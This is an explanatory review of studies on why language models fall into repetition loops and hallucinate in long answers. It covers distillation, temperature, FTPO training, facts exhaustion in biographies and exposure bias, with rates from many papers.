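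Long lists of facts can also lead to loops. Lazaridis and colleagues asked the smallest Gemma 4 model for the 88 constellations, and it looped in seven of eight attempts. In one attempt, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the remaining 41 were all "Volans", though the numbering stayed in order. Exact-match tests can miss such a loop because the number changes on every line, so the team removed list markers before comparing lines.

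Models also repeat themselves when they have no set topic. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), 6.8% of all outputs contained degenerate text, often with long repeated phrases. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models.

A loop often depends on very few token choices near its start. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports that one model's output degenerated in 26.6% of cases with greedy decoding and 5.9% with sampling. Replacing two tokens where the repetition began cut these rates to 10.8% and 0.7%.

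Small models that transcribe scanned documents can also loop often. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested models on 496 pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese, and counted outputs that both repeated themselves and ran to the length limit. The rate was 5.65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 21.98% for DeepSeek-OCR and 33.96% for gemma-3-4b. In some cases, one loop nearly doubled the computing time for a whole group of requests.

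Cardoso and colleagues reduced looping by training on pairs of transcriptions, a better one and a worse one, with looping outputs as the worse examples wherever possible. After ordinary training on correct transcriptions, gemma-3-4b still looped on 16.13% of pages, and the paired training cut this to 4.03%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B ended up looping more often than it had before any of this training, although its transcriptions had become much more accurate. Its rate rose from 0.60% to 3.23% after ordinary training, and the paired training lowered it only to 1.41%.

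## The view that loops come from steps the model failed to learn

Reasoning models learn from long worked solutions that are full of restatements, second checks and returns to an earlier point. These moves help when a solution has gone wrong, but they also make it easy to keep writing without making progress. On this view, a loop begins when the model has not learned the step that would advance the solution and instead repeats earlier work, which it has learned to do very well.

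### Small students and hard problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Each model wrote 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. Most of the models came from distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) trains on text written by a larger one (the teacher). The table gives the share of responses that looped under greedy decoding.

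| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

These rates come from the strict 30-gram test. Under a looser test (a 10-gram that appears ten times), QwQ-32B's rate would have been 49%, but nearly all the extra cases were false alarms.

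The main evidence is the gap in looping rates between OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would loop just as rarely, so the student's rate of 30%, against the teacher's 4%, means that it learned something wrongly. Difficult problems also produced more loops. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems in each exam by how often a model solved them at a temperature of 0.8. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest third and 13% of those to the easiest third.

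The two Phi-4 models were an exception, since they looped more on easy problems. They often found and presented the answer, then endlessly repeated sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text," apparently because they had failed to learn how to stop.

A gap between student and teacher proves that the student made some error in learning, but it doesn't identify the error. Pipis and colleagues therefore examined one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's responses to a question about random pairs of letters, in which the model kept restating how two letters form a word. They cut the response just before its final loop and had both models continue it five times each, using greedy decoding. The student looped every time and the teacher never did.

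They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for the ideas needed to solve the problem. GPT-5 found such an idea in one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. This result covers only one problem, but it is direct evidence that the student gave useful steps very little probability at the point where it began to loop.

### Why an easy step beats a hard one

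Pipis and colleagues explain this with a proposition. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the training text has an easy repeating step, such as restating a fact, with probability p, and the correct next step otherwise. The correct step is one of n candidates, each correct equally often, and the model cannot tell which is correct in a given case.

The model must then use the same probabilities in every case: q₀ for the repeating step and q₁ to qₙ for the candidates. Training maximises the average log-probability of the step that the text actually takes, which is

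p log q₀ + ((1 − p)/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ), where all the q's add up to 1.

This sum is largest when each step's probability equals its overall frequency in the training text:

q₀ = p, and each of q₁ to qₙ = (1 − p)/n.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the repeating step keeps its probability of 0.3, but the remaining 0.7 is split evenly among five candidates the model can't tell apart, so the correct step gets only 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore repeats, even though the training text moves forward more than twice as often as it goes back. Three such candidates would be enough to cause this. If the repetition returns the model to the same position, greedy decoding will choose the same step again.

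The same numbers show how much raising the temperature can help. At a temperature of 0.2, the model would take the repeating step 90% of the time and the correct one 2% of the time. At 1, it would take the repeating step 30% of the time and the correct one 14%. Higher temperatures bring all six steps closer to equal probability, so the correct step's probability can never exceed one in six.

### A test on artificial graphs

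To test the proposition, Pipis and colleagues trained a small model from scratch to navigate a graph. A start node leads to a root, five paths branch off from the root, and the goal is at the end of one of them. In the training walks, each move goes one node towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The only difficult move is at the root, where the model must work out which path leads to the goal.

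Under greedy decoding, the model often went back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, while choosing a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the paths were shorter, the choice at the root was easier to learn, and the model hardly looped and nearly always succeeded. (These are corrected figures, from models that the team retrained after a reader found an error in the handling of padding.)

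In another version, the training walks sometimes included wrong turns, so the model could learn to explore. Sampling at a temperature of 1 got the model out of loops, and it reached the goal 72% of the time. But it still hadn't learned which way to go, so its walks averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

### The same mistake at every restart

A model can also loop when none of the steps is hard. In another AIME response, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the same mistake and contradiction several more times.

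Pipis and colleagues reproduced this on the graph by training a model on walks that take one of the five paths at random, follow it to its end, and return to the start if it was wrong. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 20%. The trained model's probabilities were slightly uneven and tended to favour the same paths each time it returned to the start.

Greedy decoding turned these slight preferences into fixed choices. The model visited its most frequent path almost 12 times on average and reached the goal in 44% of tests. At the higher temperatures tested, it visited that path about twice and reached the goal in about 99% of tests.

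Self-reinforcement, in which each copy of a text makes the next more likely, cannot fully explain this. Greedy decoding never takes the model's second choice of path, yet that choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits to the root.

When the training walks slightly favoured untried paths, the model no longer looped under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. Training text for real models could similarly show a new approach after each failure, though Pipis and colleagues tested this only on the graph. According to *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), real models resumed from a point they had already found to be wrong in a substantial fraction of their failed solutions to AIME 2025 problems. Larger models did this less.

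### Circular meaning before circular wording

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a test of 700 problems designed to provoke loops. The problems are of seven kinds, including long division, square roots to many decimal places, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. Models of every type fell into numerical loops, which repeat digits. Statement loops, which repeat sentences, occurred mainly in reasoning models. The open reasoning models produced them in 4% to 45% of responses, and models without reasoning training in at most 3%.

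Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. However, their figures for two model families suggest that whether the two are linked depends on the type of loop.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
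| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |

Statement loops became rarer with size in both families, but numerical loops became more common in Qwen3, so its total does not show the decline. Duan and colleagues have better evidence for doubting that distillation itself causes loops. One distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, looped in 15% of its responses, about half the total rate for Qwen3-8B.

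They also examined a model's internal activity before a statement loop. They averaged the last layer's activity over each sentence and sorted the averages into 200 groups. The sentences began to cycle through the same few groups while their wording still differed, and were repeated verbatim only later. Words like "But" and "Wait" were unusually frequent just before the loop, as the model repeatedly tried to correct itself.

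This early stage makes it possible to predict some loops. A classifier gives each sentence a score x for how much the model's internal state resembles a loop, and a running total S accumulates the scores above a normal level r:

new S = max(0, old S + x − r).

If r is 0.5, scores of 0.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 produce totals of 0, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.8. An alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

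In tests on eight models, the method caught 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average at least 1,300 tokens before the wording began to repeat. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses, which is a serious weakness when loops are rare. If 100 of 1,000 responses loop, a detector that catches 75% of loops and raises false alarms on 30% of normal responses will give 75 correct alarms and 270 false ones. That might be good enough to trigger a second check that takes little compute, but not to cut responses off.

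### How far a higher temperature helps

Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap, and their evidence supports this where a step is hard to learn. In real models too, higher temperatures largely eliminated loops, but the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer solutions than their teacher. The term fits less well where the model only has slight, persistent preferences. In the graph experiment without a hard step, the model's walks were as short as those in the training data at a temperature of 1. On LoopBench, however, numerical loops persisted even at a temperature of 1.

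The best evidence on real models comes from *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) by Liquid AI, a developer of small models. The company compared a model's test scores at different temperatures before and after training it not to loop. Before the training, scores rose with temperature as loops became rarer. Afterwards, the model did best with nearly greedy decoding, and its scores fell at a temperature of 1. A high temperature seems to have helped largely by making loops rarer, though people often credit the benefit to wider exploration.

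### Training models out of loops

Liquid AI's method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), changes which token the model chooses where a loop begins. The model first writes responses at low temperatures, and a program looks for text that repeats at least four times in a row. The program marks the first token of the first repeat as rejected and chooses up to 20 other tokens to which the model gave a reasonable probability at that position.

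Training then raises the logits of these alternatives relative to the rejected token. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models trained in this way, gives the loss. If an alternative's logit exceeds the rejected token's by Δ, then

loss = w × log(1 + e^(2 − Δ)),

where the weight w is 1 up to Δ = 0 and falls to 0 at Δ = 2. An alternative therefore has no further effect on training once it is 7.4 times as probable as the rejected token. A second term keeps the logits of all other tokens close to their original values.

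FTPO cut the share of looping responses from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of Liquid AI's 2.6-billion-parameter model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B. The Jais 3 team applied it to much larger models and tested them on 3,061 prompts, mostly in mathematics and programming, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Jais 3 model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After FTPO | After reinforcement learning |
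|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 16.5% | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7B | 9.1% | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7B | 10.3% | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32B | 4.0% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36B | 5.5% | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375B | 3.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Fine-tuning made all six models loop more. About half of the text the models learned to write at this stage came from reasoning traces, which fits the idea that these traces brought looping back.

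FTPO's success also complicates the claim that loops come from steps the model failed to learn. As Liquid AI points out, the training teaches nothing new about mathematics or code, yet test scores rose, so the models could evidently reach many of the answers once they stopped repeating themselves. FTPO can also end a loop without correcting the learning error. In the example with p = 0.3 and n = 5, pushing the repeating step below 0.14 would make greedy decoding choose one of the five candidates, but the model still would not have learned which one is correct.

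The reported rates count only verbatim repetition, so they exclude cases where a model repeats itself in different words. Liquid AI also found that after FTPO, other tokens sometimes began to trigger loops, which required a second round of training, and that training for too long often created new loops.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, can also target circular reasoning that doesn't repeat text word for word. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares rewards for individual steps with ordinary rubric rewards. Its broad definition of looping includes responses with more than 20 self-correction phrases. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B looped by this definition in 48.1% of responses after training with ordinary rubric rewards and in 26.5% after training with step-wise ones. The reported accuracies imply that overall accuracy rose from about 39% to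 50%.

Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, instead use the answers a model commits to while reasoning. If the model reaches the correct answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one, their method rewards the part that led to the correct answer and penalises what followed. Added to an existing training method, it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 58.1% to 59.5%, although accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 2.8 points. They aim to reduce overthinking in general, and repetition is only one of the six signs of it they track.

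### Whether leading models still loop

Leading commercial models loop less than small open ones, but at least some still loop. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3% of LoopBench problems and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.7%. Almost all of these loops were numerical, and both models looped slightly more with reasoning switched off. Neither looped on AIME 2025. Both models date from 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may loop at different rates.

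For newer models, most of the evidence is warnings and complaints. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping all Gemini 3 models at a temperature of 1, because lower settings may cause looping, especially in complex mathematics and reasoning. *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports endless reasoning in 3% to 5% of requests when over 100 were sent at once. In *Infinite looping Thinking steps for Gemini 3 APIs*, another user wrote that about 30% of long requests for structured data failed because the model kept re-checking the format. These user reports are evidence that loops occur, but they cover particular workloads and don't establish how common loops are.

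Users may also be losing the ability to adjust the temperature. Schmalbach, a software developer who summarised Google's documentation, says that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the setting.

### From chains of reasoning to essays and reports

When Pipis and colleagues repeated part of their study on 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, smaller models again looped more, and students again looped more than their teachers. Agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions, can repeat an action instead of a sentence. *DeLoop* (2026) proposes training agents to prefer the first action that broke the loop over the one they kept repeating.

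Where only one of five candidate steps would advance a proof, all five might be acceptable in an essay. Greedy decoding could still repeat, because each candidate is less probable than the repeating step. But if the repeating step has probability p = 0.3, sampling at a temperature of 1 would advance the essay 70% of the time, compared with 14% for the proof. A higher temperature should therefore come much closer to eliminating loops in open prose than in proofs. None of these studies tested this prediction on essays, though it fits the low loop rates that Chen and Wang found for prose.

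Reports that depend on recalling many facts are a harder case. Lazaridis and colleagues asked the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model to list every episode of the television series *The Wire*. It looped in five of eight attempts with reasoning on and in none with reasoning off. Even with the edits that reduced such loops, the two larger Gemma 4 models, when allowed to write more, sometimes returned to the same uncertain fact in different words for thousands of tokens. Lazaridis and colleagues suspect that the models did not know those facts precisely, but their experiments do not establish the cause.

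## The view that both failures begin where the model's knowledge ends

A model that has used up its knowledge of a subject can stop, repeat itself or hallucinate. If it rarely stops, missing knowledge could cause both repetition and hallucination. Suppressing repetition would then be of limited help, because it adds no knowledge and the model might hallucinate more instead.

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) is the main attempt to explain repetition and hallucination together. It describes both as fallback behaviours, meaning what a model does when it lacks the knowledge to continue correctly. A third fallback, degenerate text, follows a fixed pattern or rewords earlier statements without copying them exactly. The models tested (Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3) date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest, but the argument applies to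 any model that writes one token at a time.

### Asking for more facts than exist

For their main test, Ivgi and colleagues wrote 95 questions with short, well-known lists of answers, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. Every prompt began "The following 25", although no question had more than 15 correct answers. The model continued a numbered list using greedy decoding, and a program labelled each item as correct or hallucinated when it first appeared and as repeated after that.

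Prompted for 25 planets in the solar system, one model listed the eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno. It filled the other 12 places by repeating the last four names. Most lists followed this order, with correct items first, then hallucinated ones, then repeats. Ivgi and colleagues compared the lists with random shuffles of the same labels and found that, for each of the 14 models, chance would produce an order this consistent less than once in 100 million tries.

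Free text followed the order more loosely. Llama 3 8B began a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky with mostly correct film roles. It later invented details about her parents, then reworded its own earlier sentences and finally copied them word for word.

In another test, Ivgi and colleagues replaced the subjects of 100 list questions with made-up names, such as a manga artist called Haru Tanemura, so that no correct answers existed. The Pythia models never declined to answer. Hallucinated items made up about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% of those from larger models. The larger models repeated themselves less.

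### Larger models repeat less and invent more

The same shift occurred on questions about real subjects. The Pythia models allow a clean comparison between sizes because their developers trained every size on the same data in the same way. When the prompt did not state a number, repeated items fell from 16.4 per list in small Pythia models to 9.7 in large ones, while hallucinated items rose from 2.9 to 6.2. The shift was only partial, since hallucinated items rose by about half as much as repeated items fell.

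Longer training had a similar effect. After its first few billion tokens of training, Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself. Later versions gave more correct answers and more hallucinated ones. Training models to follow instructions usually strengthened this effect. The exception was the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B, which often ended its list early or changed the subject and so produced fewer items of every kind. The share of hallucinations among the facts it gave hardly changed.

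Larger models also recall more correct answers, so these counts do not mean that they are less reliable per fact. Min and colleagues had found that larger models in the same family generally had higher factual precision. Plausible false statements are the practical worry, because a reader has to check them but can spot a repeated line immediately.

### Less repetition, more hallucination, fewer correct facts

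Ivgi and colleagues then changed only how the model chose tokens. Pythia-12B completed each list five times at each of several temperatures. As the temperature rose, its lists contained fewer repeated items, fewer correct items and more hallucinated ones. Two smaller Pythia models behaved the same way, and raising p in nucleus sampling had the same effect as raising the temperature.

Once a model has used up the correct answers, preventing repetition leads to hallucination. Suppose a model has named all five colours of the Olympic rings but continues the list. It gives "blue" a probability of 0.6 and each of four colours that are not in the rings a probability of 0.1. If a rule stops it from repeating a colour, it can only name one of the four wrong ones.

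| Temperature | Repeats "blue" | Adds a wrong colour |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |

No temperature can produce a correct sixth colour, so every repeat that sampling avoids becomes a hallucination unless the model stops.

The loss of correct facts has a different cause, because it happens while correct answers are still available. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that random sampling skips facts in which the model has little confidence. If the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, while sampling at a temperature of 1 picks a different token 49% of the time. The model may or may not return to that answer later in the list.

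Reducing repetition doesn't have to cause more errors if the model can still produce a correct continuation. Liquid AI's training against loops, for example, raised test scores. But a model asked for a sixth colour of the Olympic rings has no correct answer to give, so its only good option is to end the list.

### Telling the model to stop

Ivgi and colleagues changed the prompt to try to get the models to end their lists. For models without instruction training, they put three short example lists before each question. One example was introduced as a list of 25 moons of Mars, but gave only the two that exist before moving on to a new list. The Pythia and OLMo models rarely followed the examples and still hallucinated more than seven items per list on average. Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 changed the subject much more often, in some cases leaving 20 of the 25 places empty on average. Even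 so, the share of hallucinated items grew with model size.

Ivgi and colleagues told the instruction-trained models to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more. Nearly all of these models hallucinated more than they had without these instructions. The researchers suggest that the models were, in a sense, sure of their false answers.

They conclude that fallback behaviours are unavoidable in current models, which seems too strong. The new instruction was added to a prompt that still specified 25 items, so the models received conflicting requests. Llama 3's response to the examples also shows that some models can leave a list unfinished when shown how.

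A later paper, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), studied small models acting as agents, which often repeated an action that had just failed. Here too, simply telling the agents not to repeat themselves did not reduce repetition across 24 tasks, but blocking the repeated action during decoding did.

### How much of the pattern the test builds in

The order within a list is weaker evidence than its tiny p-values make it seem. An item counts as repeated only if it has appeared before, so repeats necessarily come late. If a program with no knowledge to run out of picked 25 names at random from a fixed set of 13, the chance of a repeat would be zero for the first name, 62% for the thirteenth and 85% for the last. Random shuffles of the labels ignore this constraint, so they are too easy a baseline to beat.

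The forced length also ensures that errors come late, because once a model has named the eight planets, every further item must be wrong or repeated. The label "hallucination" is debatable, since Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno are real bodies that astronomers once classed as planets. They were arguably the best available answers to a prompt that required 25 planets.

Neither objection explains why correct items tend to come before hallucinated ones, since the model could have mixed them from the start. This order suggests that models write what they know best first. The lists without a stated number also partly answer the objection about forced length, because repetition still gave way to hallucination in larger models.

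For biographies, Ivgi and colleagues also measured the ratio of different tokens to total tokens. Wikipedia texts of up to 512 tokens typically scored between 0.7 and 0.8, while the weaker models' biographies fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens. This ratio falls with length anyway, so the drop alone is not evidence of a fallback. The gap between the models and Wikipedia is better evidence of excessive repetition, but it does not show that missing knowledge is the cause. Ivgi and colleagues describe the subjects of these biographies as well known in one part of the paper and as rare in another. If the subjects are well known, missing knowledge would be a poor explanation for the repetition.

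More fundamentally, these experiments create uncertainty in the model, by asking for facts that do not exist or that few texts mention, but never measure it. Ivgi and colleagues add that the uncertainty may not show in the token probabilities, because a fallback can make its own tokens very probable. That would reconcile their account with Mahaut and Franzon's finding that naturally occurring loops start with high confidence, but it also makes the account harder to test, since neither high nor low confidence would count against it.

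Lack of knowledge is also easy to confuse with a failure to stop. Models without instruction training usually do not produce an end marker, so most of the models in this study could end a list only by changing the subject. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes two newer models that failed to stop. NVIDIA-Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, given a garbled string, wrote that it should ask the user for clarification, then continued with 19,498 tokens of analysis until it reached the length limit. A Qwen3.5 model composed a suitable request for clarification, labelled it as final and then announced it repeatedly. Both models had found a suitable reply, so a missing fact cannot explain why they went on.

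One of the loops that Lazaridis and colleagues found fits the fallback account better. The smallest Gemma 4 model's list of constellations went from mostly correct entries to repeats of "Volans" with no long run of invented names in between, which suggests that a model can skip the middle stage. The prompt had a correct answer, since all 88 constellations exist.

### Longer answers have lower precision

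Zhao and colleagues asked the narrower question of why a smaller share of the facts is correct in longer answers. They had an August 2024 version of GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people with greedy decoding, and changed only the requested length. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

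They tested three explanations on the biographies. Early errors might cause later ones, or the growing text might make it harder for the model to stay accurate. The model might also use its reliable knowledge first and fill the remaining length with less certain claims, which they call facts exhaustion.

### Testing for the effect of early errors

The first test looked for errors that cluster. Zhao and colleagues turned each biography into a series of zeros and ones, with x = 1 for an unsupported fact and x = 0 for a supported one. They then calculated the autocorrelation, which measures whether facts k places apart tend to be wrong together:

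r(k) = Σ (xₜ − m)(xₜ₊ₖ − m) / Σ (xₜ − m)²,

where m is the average of the series. A value of zero means that an error has no bearing on the fact k places later.

For neighbouring facts, the correlation (r) was about 0.1 in GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At greater distances it was close to zero. Zhao and colleagues call the effect weak and short-lived.

A correlation of 0.1 can still noticeably change the chance that the next fact is wrong. If 10% of all facts are wrong, the chance of an error is 19% after a wrong fact and 9% after a correct one. But the effect fades so fast that each error would lead to only about 0.11 further errors in total. Some of that may come from splitting sentences into facts, since one mistaken clause can yield two neighbouring false facts.

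In the second test, Zhao and colleagues made the first sentence of each biography less accurate and had GPT-4o write the rest. In their example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The table shows the precision of each part.

| Opening | First sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
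| Altered | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

Precision fell by only half a point in the second sentence and rose slightly in the later text as a whole. The later text also contained fewer facts, 58.6 on average instead of 60.4, so the model may have left out some doubtful details.

This is direct evidence that a small early error need not damage the rest of a biography, but it does not cover more serious errors. The altered sentences were still 83% correct, and little else in a biography depends on the exact date of birth. A wrong profession or nationality would affect far more of the later text.

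### Testing for the effect of a longer text

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of a longer text by asking for biographies in two parts. The first part covered the person's early life or personal life in 100 to 500 words. The second covered the person's career in 200 words, and they scored only this part.

The length of the first part made almost no difference to precision in the career section. When the first part covered early life, precision was 92.50% after about 100 words and 92.26% after about 400. When it covered personal life, precision was 92.49% after about 150 words and 92.79% after about 450. Within this range, therefore, a longer first part did not make GPT-4o less accurate when it moved to a new topic.

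### One topic against two

The final test kept the total length the same and changed how much GPT-4o wrote about each topic in a single answer. In the single-topic setting, it wrote one 400-word answer about a person's early life and another about the person's career. In the two-topic setting, it wrote two 400-word answers with 200 words on each topic, and the second answer reversed the order of the topics. Both settings therefore produced 400 words on each topic in total.

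The two-topic answers were more precise for all three pairs of topics, by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For early life and career, precision was 88.27% with two topics and 86.02% with one. For early life and personal life, it was 85.35% with two topics and 82.49% with one.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that facts exhaustion is the main cause of the decline. In their tests, early errors and long context had little effect, but going further into one topic lowered precision. The answers in that last comparison were equally long and covered the same topics, which is strong evidence that length alone does not cause the decline.

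It is less clear that the model's knowledge keeps running out as the text grows. Suppose that the number of facts is proportional to length, and that the first 100 words of a 500-word biography have the same precision as a 100-word biography, 94.5%. For the whole text to have a precision of 90.5%, the other 400 words must have a precision of about 89.5%, since (94.5 + 4 × 89.5) / 5 = 90.5. If the second hundred words also have a precision of 89.5%, a 200-word biography should have a precision of 92.0%, close to the 92.2% that Zhao and colleagues measured.

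The averages are therefore consistent with a text that has an unusually reliable opening and a fairly constant error rate after that. The model may well put the facts it is most sure of first, but there is little sign that it was running out of knowledge between 200 and 500 words.

The topic seems to matter more than the length. GPT-4o's career sections had a precision of about 92.5% at 200 words. If a 200-word section on early life contains as many facts as one on a career, the two-topic average of 88.27% implies a precision of about 84% for early life. The gap between the topics would then be more than eight points, compared with about two points between texts on one topic and texts on two. This fits the idea that errors occur where a model's knowledge is limited, because reference works usually record a person's career in more detail than their childhood.

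Obscure details are harder to find on Wikipedia or through Google even when they are true, so some of the apparent decline in accuracy may come from a lack of evidence to check the details against, rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge.

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples does not fit facts exhaustion. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, which they mark as unsupported. In its 100-word biography, GPT-4o had already dated the start of that post to February 2010. The error was therefore in a fact that the shorter biography had included, not in a more obscure one added for length.

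### Later evidence from other models and tasks

The experiments with altered sentences, context length and topics all used the same version of GPT-4o, and none of the requested answers exceeded about 800 words. That version was also a poor choice for studying much longer texts. *LongWeave* (2025), a test of long-form writing, found that it averaged only about a tenth of the requested length when the target was 8,000 tokens. The results may therefore not carry over to reports of several thousand words.

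Newer models still become less accurate as an answer goes on. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this in eleven open models. On one set of factual prompts, about 11% of Qwen3-32B's claims were unsupported at the start of an answer and roughly 28% at the end. Running out of known facts could cause such a decline, but Chakrabarti blames the way models choose among tokens, partly because using a stronger model to guide those choices removed 35% to 74% of hallucinations later in the answer. Although the method was designed to leave the average disagreement between the two models unchanged, the stronger model may have contributed knowledge as well as better choices.

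A cleaner test of facts exhaustion prevents the model from choosing which facts to give first. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) did this by asking 16 open models five questions on each of 600 topics, first separately and then all five in one prompt. In the combined answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first question to 30.1% for the fifth.

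A model answering five set questions cannot leave the facts it is least certain of until the end, so running out of well-known facts does not predict this decline. The order of the questions might explain part of it, because another language model wrote them from a Wikipedia article and may have tended to begin with the best-known fact. Comparing scores across the same five positions when the questions are answered separately would show how much the order matters.

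In nearly every model, 73% to 78% of the facts were either right in both the separate and combined answers or wrong in both, and wrong in both was more common. Most of the remaining facts were right when asked for alone and wrong in the combined answer. Missing knowledge therefore seems to explain most of the errors in these long answers, but a substantial minority were about facts the model could state in another setting, as with Kakru's appointment.

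Fiction is a useful contrast because a story doesn't depend on real facts. *Lost in Stories* (2026) counted contradictions in stories written by models and found about as many per page in long stories as in short ones. This fits facts exhaustion, which predicts a rising error rate only where reliable facts become scarce. The support is indirect, because contradicting an earlier chapter is a different kind of error from giving a false date.

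Yet accuracy can also fall in tasks that need no stored facts. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks with one exact answer, such as multiplying matrices. The models were more accurate early in their answers than late. In one task, they only had to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, A with T and C with G. Accuracy fell as the answer grew, even after the researchers accounted for earlier mistakes, but 95% of that fall occurred within the first 67 letters.

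If biographies have an effect that levels off this early, the context-length test could have missed it, because even the shortest first part had about 100 words. Early errors also had a different effect in the DNA task. When Amit and colleagues replaced correct letters in a model's earlier output with wrong ones, its later letters became less accurate, whereas altering the first sentence had hardly harmed GPT-4o's biographies.

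## The view that early errors cause later ones

Snowballing is the process in which an early error makes later errors in the same answer more likely. For example, a model that wrongly describes a painter as a composer in a biography will probably go on to list symphonies, which it might never have invented without the first mistake. If snowballing is common, many errors late in a long text do not come from missing knowledge, and catching the first error would prevent others.

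### Learning from human text, continuing its own

During training, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote. When it writes an answer, it predicts each token from its own text, which may contain kinds of mistakes that were rare in training. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) distinguishes it from error propagation, the build-up of errors that the mismatch may cause. The mismatch follows from the training method, but only experiments can show whether errors build up.

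Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, borrowed limits on this build-up from research on machines that learn by imitation. If a model's average error per token is ε when it continues human text, its total error R over T tokens of its own text satisfies

Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε.

For 100 tokens and an average error of 0.001, the total error could range from 0.1, if earlier errors have no effect on later tokens, to 10, if each error spoils everything after it.

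Arora and colleagues then had a small GPT-2 model continue 20,000 openings from Wikipedia. They measured error as disagreement with another GPT-2 model, which they had trained further on Wikipedia text. The total error grew almost with the square of the text's length. With greedy decoding, it was 61% higher than it would have been if early errors had not caused later ones, and with sampling it was 39% higher. However, about 90% of the 4-grams in the greedy text were repeats, so much of this error may have been looping rather than false statements.

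He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, found little build-up of errors. They gave a model either human text or its own text to continue, and compared the quality of the continuations. With 20 to 60 words of preceding text, human text improved the scores by less than 1%, and the advantage hardly grew with length. Even when the preceding text was shuffled words, the model soon returned to fairly normal prose.

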